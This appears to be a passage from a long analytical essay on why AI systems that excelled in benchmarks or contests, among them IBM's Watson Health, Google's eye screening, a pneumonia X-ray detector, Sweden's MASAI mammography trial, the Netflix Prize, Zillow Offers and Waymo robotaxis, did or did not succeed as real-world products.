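Choi also explained why IBM would not run a trial voluntarily. Hospitals were already buying the system, so a good result would add little, while a disappointing one would be bad news for the whole company. The rule for when Watson should buzz applies here too. If a good result would raise IBM's profit by 1 unit and a bad one would reduce it by 4, a trial is worthwhile only if IBM is more than 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%, sure of success, even before counting the trial's cost. If regulators had banned sales without a trial, IBM would have had no sales to lose and could have justified a trial at much lower odds, as long as the expected profit covered the cost.

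Andrew Norden, the deputy health chief who left IBM in August 2017, rejected the idea that the company should have run a trial before selling the system. He pointed out that doctors accept many practices without a randomised trial. Nobody had run one on parachutes for paratroopers, he said, because their value is intuitively obvious. He considered the value of bringing the best information to medical decisions just as obvious.

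He was right that some things don't need a trial. Nearly everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies and nearly everyone with a working one survives, so a few cases are enough to show the benefit. The result is also immediate, and we understand why parachutes work. Watson for Oncology had none of these advantages. Without its advice, a doctor would usually have made the decision and been right most of the time, and it could take years to find out how a patient fared.

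Suppose 70% of patients survive three years without Watson. Suppose also that Watson changes 5% of treatment decisions, as in the large Chinese breast cancer study, and that each change raises the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is a generous assumption. Overall survival then rises from 70% to 70.5%. No doctor could notice a rise that small from experience, or an equally small fall if the changes were harmful.

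The same numbers also support Norden's case, because a survival trial would need about 130,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. Even if Watson changed 13.6% of decisions, as it did for the Indian tumour board, each group would need more than 17,000 patients. IBM could not realistically have run a trial that large before its first sale.

IBM could have run a smaller trial that measured treatment decisions. Researchers would randomly assign patients to doctors with or without Watson, and outside experts would judge the treatments without knowing which group they came from. In Bangkok, the panel found the doctors' choice unacceptable in 15% of cases. About 700 patients in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 15% to 10%, and by its own count IBM had sixty times that many.

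The comparison also assumes that Watson supplied the best information available, which is what a trial would have tested. The Bangkok results later cast doubt on that assumption. And even though parachutes clearly work in general, a new model should still be tested before soldiers jump with it.

Norden was more cautious in private than in public. His remark about parachutes appeared in September 2017, two or three months after his critical presentations to colleagues.

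### The sale of Watson Health

Watson Health's customers began ending their contracts in 2017, according to Doug Meil, a former Explorys employee who has written a history of the company. In May 2018 IBM laid off hundreds of people, mostly at Phytel, Explorys and Truven. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Coffee break reading* notes that all three had been market leaders when IBM bought them. KMWorld's *AI The issue is execution* reports that executives described the cuts as a normal adjustment after several acquisitions. By the end of 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson. Manipal, the source of the best-known agreement figures, ended its contract that December.

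IBM then turned to less ambitious products. In 2019, an IBM executive quoted by Schlingman in the laboratory news site Dark Daily listed back-office tools for operational decisions first among the company's health care priorities. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics in 2020 and had also dropped Watson for Oncology by July 2021, when Lohr's article appeared. At that point Watson Health was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year but made no profit.

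On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) gives the reported price as more than $1 billion, though the exact figure is not public, and says IBM kept the core Watson technology. IBM had paid about four times as much for the acquisitions alone.

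The buyer completed the purchase on June 30, 2022, renamed the business Merative, and closed parts of it. Meil (2023) records that the last Explorys systems were shut down in late 2022 and that Phytel ended in 2023.

Other parts are still growing. In September 2025 Truven bought Springbuk, which analyses health data for employers, according to Holland & Knight (2025), the law firm that advised Springbuk. In November 2026 Merative was promoting Truven's claims database, the Cúram system for managing government benefits, and a new Merge imaging platform with AI tools for radiologists. It did not mention a tool for advising on cancer treatment in its announcements. Merge and Truven had products and customers before IBM bought them, so the *Jeopardy!* victory contributed little to the businesses that lasted.

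### Four explanations for the failure

People who worked on Watson or studied it disagree about why IBM failed in health care. Their explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The technology came too early | Products that depend least on AI do best, and better AI would have fixed the main faults |
| IBM built the wrong product | The same technology succeeds in simpler or narrower uses |
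| IBM managed the business badly | Sound companies decline after IBM buys them and do better under another owner |
| Hospitals would not pay enough | Even products that clearly help patients fail to make a profit |

Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School favours the first explanation and part of the second. He told Lohr that IBM had chosen the hardest possible goal with an immature technology. His account fits the Oncology Expert Advisor, which could not reliably reconstruct a patient's treatment history from the records at MD Anderson. It fits Watson for Oncology less well, because better language processing would not have corrected a badly chosen training case or made American advice suitable for Korea.

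Arvind Krishna, who succeeded Rometty, mostly blames the choice of product. In Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he says IBM should have sold building blocks instead of one large application, and that it picked perhaps the hardest field. Watson's record outside medicine supports him. By 2021 IBM claimed 40,000 Watson customers, many of whom used it for routine work such as answering customers' questions. Cordon and Kaboli (2022) write that AI struggles when conditions vary from place to place, which makes a single cancer adviser for the whole world an especially difficult product.

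But some early customers had the opposite complaint. Darrow reports that large companies wanted a finished product and found that Watson was a set of technologies they would have to combine themselves. That suits a bank with its own programmers better than a hospital without any. A narrow product could also fail. IBM dropped Watson for Genomics even though it did one limited task fairly well.

The acquired companies provide the best evidence of poor management. Meil argues that IBM over-promoted Watson while neglecting the products existing customers relied on. Phytel and Explorys declined under IBM and never recovered, while Truven and Merge have expanded under their new owners, which is much what we would expect if IBM had managed them poorly. But Meil is an insider whose company suffered, and we don't know how these businesses would have done if IBM had never bought them. IBM may also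 have overpaid for them, since Truven's previous owner had paid only $1.25 billion for it in 2012.

Krishna also says that IBM had no people who sold to doctors or dealt with the Food and Drug Administration. WRAL TechWire reports that in 2022 he gave this as the reason for selling the division. The claim seems exaggerated. MM+M notes that IBM had worked with health systems for decades, and it had just bought several companies with thousands of health care clients. It then laid off many of their staff, which partly explains any expertise it lacked by 2022.

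Some evidence suggests that hospitals would not pay enough. The investment bank Jefferies reported in 2017 that potential clients were backing away because of the consulting costs. But by 2021 customers were paying Watson Health nearly $1 billion a year, so many were willing to buy health data and software. It is unclear whether they would also have paid for good cancer advice.

Under any of the four explanations, hospitals would have cancelled, the division would have lost money and IBM would have sold it cheaply, so these familiar facts don't help us choose between them. The success of Truven and Merge is also ambiguous, because they depend little on Watson, sell products their customers already understand and no longer belong to IBM. Separate figures for the losses from the cancer products and from the acquired companies would help to distinguish a bad product from bad management, but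 IBM's published accounts don't include them.

The evidence seems strongest that IBM chose its product badly and that its managers neglected the companies they had bought. The explanation based on price is the hardest to assess, because testing it requires a product that hospitals knew was effective and still refused to buy. IBM never ran the trial that could have shown whether Watson for Oncology was effective.

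## What happened when image-reading systems that matched specialists reached clinics?

Grading medical images suits AI much better than choosing cancer treatments does. The benchmark task is nearly the same as the clinical one, hospitals have millions of stored images to learn from, and specialists or a later biopsy can usually confirm the right answer. If task mismatch and missing data caused most of Watson's trouble, image-reading systems should have worked well in clinics. The best-studied ones stayed accurate on real patients, but how much patients benefited also depended on cameras, internet connections and what doctors did with the output.

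### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with signs of the disease to an eye specialist.

In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a test of a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) in the medical journal *JAMA*. The network gives each photograph a score, and its developers choose the cut-off at which a score counts as disease. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity, because the network catches more true cases, but it also lowers specificity, because more healthy people are flagged. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the results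 at two cut-offs.

| Test photographs | Aim of the cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,963 from the US | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| 9,963 from the US | Few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| 1,748 from France | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| 1,748 from France | Few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The ground truth was the majority verdict of at least seven American eye doctors, according to *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning*.

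*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports the next test, on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The network found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and its specificity was only slightly lower (96% against 98%). But the test excluded photographs that were too unclear to grade, which later caused the clinics the most trouble.

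MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. That is about 22,500 patients per specialist. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply, while Google's system was expected to return a result in under 10 minutes.

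Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses over eight months at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses found the rejections frustrating when they saw no disease in the image, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it.

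Rejected images can lead to more missed cases than grading errors do. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the system rejects the photographs of 21 of them. If it finds 97% of the cases among the other 79, it misses about 2 through grading errors. If half of the 21 never make the extra trip, the programme misses about 10 more, and a test on gradable images would not count any of them.

The system also had to send each photograph to a remote computer. This took 60 to 90 seconds per image, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the connection sometimes failed. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

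The nurses also saw advantages. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings, and these nurses hoped the system's results would prove them right. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

Google changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that people travelled only if they needed to. This solved the patients' problem but used some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save. Google also published the faults of its own product, which IBM avoided doing with Watson for Oncology.

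The system's benchmark accuracy carried over to local patients, but its output often failed to reach them intact and in time. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked each image found 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. Beede's team apparently did its fieldwork alongside this study, so the high accuracy and the nurses' frustration probably come from the same deployment.

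In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai results, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several supposed advantages "implied but unproven". One was that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral appointment. They also pointed out that finding more disease helps only if the health system can treat it, and Thailand's shortage of specialists limits treatment as well as screening.

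### A million screenings

India has used Google's system on a much larger scale. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google in 2018, and the system had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu by the time Brant and colleagues checked its performance. They had American eye doctors grade a random sample of photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. For the two most severe grades of retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate. Moderate cases are also sent to a specialist, so the system referred every patient who had severe disease and a gradable photograph.

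These figures could be too favorable. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and the sample left out photographs that the graders could not agree on, which were probably among the hardest.

The system still rejected many images. It judged 947 photographs (20.9%) ungradable, about the same share as in the Thai clinics years earlier. Human graders judged only 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so they could read at least 351 of the photographs that the system rejected. The system rejected about a third of the photographs of people over 60, compared with 15% of those of younger people. Every patient whose photographs were rejected needed a referral. A hospital could ask for a looser quality threshold, but the system would then grade worse photographs and probably make more mistakes.

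In 2024 Google licensed the system to three companies in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that total screenings had passed one million across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. This is a real deployment, but the number of screenings doesn't measure how many people got treatment or kept their sight.

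Accuracy did not guarantee use in the United States. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration cleared IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that needs no specialist to check its results. Yet Brant and colleagues cite a database covering 107 million American patients that recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for such AI screenings from 2019 to 2023. The database may not capture every use, but the contrast with Tamil Nadu is large. One likely reason is that many of the patients in Tamil Nadu live far from an eye doctor.

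### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Google checked its system on Thai and Indian patients before relying on it there. Without such checks, distribution shift can go unnoticed, because a network may perform well on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training images for reasons that do not apply elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how this happens. They rebuilt CheXNet, a chest X-ray reader whose developers said in 2017 that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists. They trained versions of it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and tested them on new X-rays from those places and from Indiana.

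They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on X-rays from both hospitals seemed far better on the mixture because it could tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the detectors trained on one hospital. Mount Sinai's radiologists had noted possible pneumonia on 34.2% of its X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH.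 Scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

A network trained only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because most other regions of the image also revealed it, perhaps through differences in how each hospital processed or compressed its files.

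The researchers then tested their explanation by changing only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5% of patients at both had it, the detector scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the share to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH, the detector used information unrelated to disease to reach 0.899 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but it scored only 0.641 in Indiana.

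Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The detector trained on both hospitals also scored highest there, which suggests that the extra data did no harm and that the main fault was in the test on X-rays from the training hospitals, which overstated the detector's performance. A buyer who saw only that test's score of 0.931 would still have expected too much.

Eye-screening products on the market in 2025 still performed very differently on local patients. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited the makers of 25 systems approved for sale in Europe to a test on about 200,000 screening visits in London. Eight agreed, and their systems all found at least 95% of the most advanced cases but wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy. The companies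 that declined may have had worse systems, so the full range could be wider. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports an even wider range among systems tested in India, with specificity from 14% to 96%.

Some of this variation probably comes from the cameras. A Singaporean system was trained on photographs that experts took in hospitals after widening patients' pupils with drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 86% when field workers in India went from house to house with a handheld camera and no drops.

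### Why rarer disease brings more false alarms

As with the Leeds program's appendicitis diagnoses, a system's alarms are less reliable where the disease is rarer, even at the same sensitivity and specificity:

false alarms per true case found = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence)

Prevalence is the share of people screened who have the disease. The table applies the Indian figures for severe retinopathy, 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity, to 10,000 people. The middle row uses the prevalence in the Indian sample, and the other two rows use hypothetical prevalences.

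| Prevalence | True cases found | False alarms | False alarms per true case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,940 | 288 | 0.15 |
| 3.7% | 359 | 347 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 97 | 356 | 3.7 |

The number of true cases falls by 95%, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most people are healthy in every row. A system tested at a specialist eye hospital, where disease is common, can therefore look much more precise than it will in a village clinic. In Tamil Nadu, only about half of the system's severe gradings were right, which matches the middle row. Some of the people it wrongly graded as severe may still have needed a referral because they had moderate disease.

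Rarity and distribution shift can also combine to increase false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia detector's cut-off to catch about 95% of cases in each test. On the mixed X-rays from the two training hospitals, about 10% of which showed pneumonia, the detector raised 2.6 false alarms per true case. In Indiana, where 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, it raised about 76. If its specificity had stayed the same, the rarity of pneumonia in Indiana would have increased the number to roughly 30. The detector's lower accuracy there accounts for the rest.

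### Radiologists with an AI assistant

Many hospitals want AI to advise radiologists rather than work alone, hoping that each will catch the other's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a 2023 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research by having professional radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI alone did better than the radiologists did on average. Showing them its predictions did not improve their average readings, although giving them the patient's clinical history did.

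The researchers traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgements came from the same image. If the same faint shadow influences both, counting it as two pieces of evidence makes the radiologist too confident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help.

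Other doctors have benefited from AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Software that pointed out possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software shows doctors where to look, and they can immediately check whether something is there, which is harder to do with a probability of pneumonia. Sánchez found no such gain in the one randomised trial of doctors using a language model for open-ended diagnosis.

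Relying on this kind of help may make doctors perform worse in some situations. In another study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had become used to the colonoscopy software found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before it arrived. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. In a mammography experiment, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Radiologists can thus give AI too little weight in one setting and too much in another, and it is hard to predict from the AI's score how well a doctor will perform with it.

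### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that an image-reading system can improve care comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in such programmes, and most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) notes that the programmes are short of radiologists.

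The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Radiologists still read every mammogram, with one reading those scored 1 to 9 and two reading those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The program also gave the radiologists its assessment to help them decide.

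Sánchez summarises the trial's results, including the final analysis of interval cancers (cancers found between screenings).

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If one reading replaced two for most women, about 88% of the mammograms had a single reader. The increase in cancers found is too large to put down to chance. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI reading was not worse on this measure, which is what it was designed to show.

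An interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just small enough that it could have been due to chance. A trial of a few thousand women would have found too few cancers to support a useful conclusion.

MASAI probably succeeded partly because its benefit did not depend entirely on radiologists weighing the AI's opinion correctly. The AI's score determined how many people read each mammogram, which saved work whether or not the radiologists trusted it. It also helped that Sweden already had good equipment, a regular screening programme and hospitals ready to treat the women it recalled, because a better reading can't help anyone without them. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had also tested AI on local women, running a system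 on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who had later developed interval cancers. But MASAI compared the whole package with standard reading, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the advice to radiologists.

AI could also serve as a third reader. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), this worked better than two radiologists alone. But it still requires both human readings, so it offers less to a programme that is short of staff.

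A later version of the software may do better in tests without leading to fewer missed cancers. When researchers compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on stored mammograms, the share of screen-detected cancers that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, it stayed at about 45%. Radiologists had already found the screen-detected cancers, so the newer version improved mainly on cancers they could see without it.

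Even the 45% overstates what patients would gain. In MASAI, a top score sent the mammogram to two radiologists, yet interval cancers fell by only about 12%. Standard reading also uses two radiologists, and the radiologists still have to see the cancer and recall the woman. Some interval cancers may also be invisible at the time of screening, whatever score the software gives.

MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm. AI reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening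 but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. Following both groups through later screenings could help separate these possibilities. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, those screenings should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

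## Which contest winners outside medicine became working products?

The mammography software in Sweden's MASAI trial did nearly the same job researchers had tested it on. If that similarity helps explain its success, the same pattern should appear outside medicine. We can compare the cases on four points: what the contest scored, what the product had to do, how long it took to arrive, and what its maker stood to gain.

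### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. Its 480 chips, which IBM had designed for chess, examined about 200 million positions a second. Chess suits this method because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, but few customers have a problem like that. IBM suggested that the same kind of computing could help with drug design and financial risk, but the chess chips couldn't be used for either. IBM turned down a rematch, retired the machine and never sold a comparable product.

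IBM still benefited, because the chips sat inside one of its ordinary business computers, the RS/6000 SP, and the match advertised that computer around the world. Other companies sold chess programs to the public, and in 2006 one such program, Deep Fritz, beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million past ratings of one to five stars and scored entrants by their root mean squared error (RMSE):

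RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Cinematch's error was about 0.95, so the target was about 0.86. Netflix tried to prevent teams from winning by tuning their programs to the test. According to the Caltech magazine article *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a public leaderboard listed the teams' errors on one set of ratings, but the prize depended on a second set, for which only Netflix knew the results.

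Netflix wanted better recommendations. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an insider's account of the company's methods, calls the rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to measure. A program with a lower rating error can still give worse recommendations. Suppose a member would give three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. One program predicts 4, 3 and 2. It is wrong by a full star each time, for an RMSE of 1, but puts the films in the right order. Another predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 3, for an RMSE of about 0.45. The second program would easily win the contest but would recommend the wrong film first.

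A year into Netflix's contest, a team called KorBell won an interim prize for reducing prediction error by 8.43%. The team had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. Netflix looked at the best two, which together had an error of 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5%, or nearly nine tenths of the full gain. Netflix's engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to update as new ones arrived. Both were still in use in 2013.

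A team reached 10% two years later by blending hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. People also rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate predictions can be, and Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the prize target. Meanwhile, members were now streaming films, so Netflix could see what they played, browsed and searched for, and predicted ratings became one of many factors in choosing what to show them.

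The contest was probably still a bargain, since Netflix got two useful algorithms and the work of thousands of teams for $1 million. According to Amatriain, a better algorithm can be worth millions of dollars, so Netflix had every reason to use the full winning entry if it would have helped. Its decision not to is good evidence that the last improvements in the score did little for the service.

### Zillow's home-buying business

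Zillow, a US property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home would sell for. In 2017 it opened a public contest to improve the estimate, and in 2019 it announced that the winners of the $1 million prize had beaten its own model by about 13%. By 2021 Zillow reported a median error of about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes. The error is lower for homes on the market partly because the estimate can use the seller's asking price.

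In 2018 Zillow also started buying homes through Zillow Offers, which paid the owner in cash, made repairs and resold the home. The 7% median error is more relevant here, because an owner who asks for a cash offer usually hasn't listed the home yet. On a $400,000 home, 7% is $28,000, and half of the estimates miss by more than that. Zillow could reduce the error by inspecting the home, but the owner would often still know more about it.

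Zillow could not count on its high and low estimates cancelling out, because owners decided which offers to accept. Suppose a company offers its estimated price for each of 300 homes, all worth $300,000. A third of the offers are exactly right, a third are $15,000 too low and a third are $15,000 too high. The owners know roughly what their homes are worth, so they accept the high offers more often, and the company overpays on average.

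| Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | 100 | 10 | −$150,000 |
| $300,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $315,000 | 100 | 60 | $900,000 |
| All | 300 | 100 | $750,000 |

The company overpays by $7,500 per home, or 2.5%, even though its average estimate was exactly right. If it was counting on a profit of $6,000 per home, it loses $1,500 on each instead. It could lower all its offers, but fewer owners would accept, and those who did would still tend to be the ones whose homes it had overvalued. Better estimates would help, so the contest had some value. But comparing estimates with sale prices can't reveal this problem, because it gives the homes the company would fail to buy as much weight as the ones it would buy.

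Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. That November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, or 8% of Zillow's average selling price.

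Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure of its home-buying business on the unpredictability of home prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company found it too hard to forecast prices six months ahead. It had also run short of capacity to renovate and resell homes, so it held them for longer.

Zillow did not mention owners' choices about which offers to accept, and its accounts don't show how much those choices cost. They were probably not the main cause of the sudden loss, because owners had always been free to refuse low offers, yet the homes division's loss jumped from about $118 million in the first half of 2021 to $422 million in the third quarter. A wrong forecast would explain the jump better. The two problems also make each other worse, since a company that has missed a slowdown makes too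 many high offers, and owners are glad to take them.

Contestants had to predict what a home would sell for, while Zillow Offers had to choose which homes to buy and predict their prices months ahead. Zillow had a reason to keep buying, because revenue from Zillow Offers was six times what it had been a year earlier. But unlike IBM with its cancer adviser, Zillow was also risking its own money on its system's predictions, and that didn't prevent the mistake.

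### From the Urban Challenge to robotaxis

The US defence research agency DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a desert course of roughly 140 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place in November 2007 in a mock town that DARPA built on a former air force base. Eleven vehicles had to drive about 60 miles through it, obeying traffic rules among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six finished, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won the $2 million first prize.

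Driving in traffic was the right kind of task, but the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. At 60 miles, it was also far too short to measure safety. Human drivers in the cities where robotaxis now operate have about one police-reported crash every 250,000 miles. A car that crashed a hundred times as often would still have a good chance of finishing the course without a crash.

People who had worked on the DARPA races later led Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to the cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road by the following year. Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. Two competitors, Uber and General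 Motors' subsidiary Cruise, closed their programmes after accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Robotaxis are now a working product. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a public Waymo service in September. That month the company completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Demand doesn't guarantee a profit, though, because the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

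The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% met that standard. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That rate is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

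These judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion. The study also depends on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Developers' own tests often look better than outsiders' tests, so it is reassuring that the outside estimate for injury crashes, 81%, is so close. The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different crashes. Waymo also adjusts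 the human figures for the parts of the city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people don't report. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is strong, but the size of the advantage depends on these choices.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over 271 million miles of human driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

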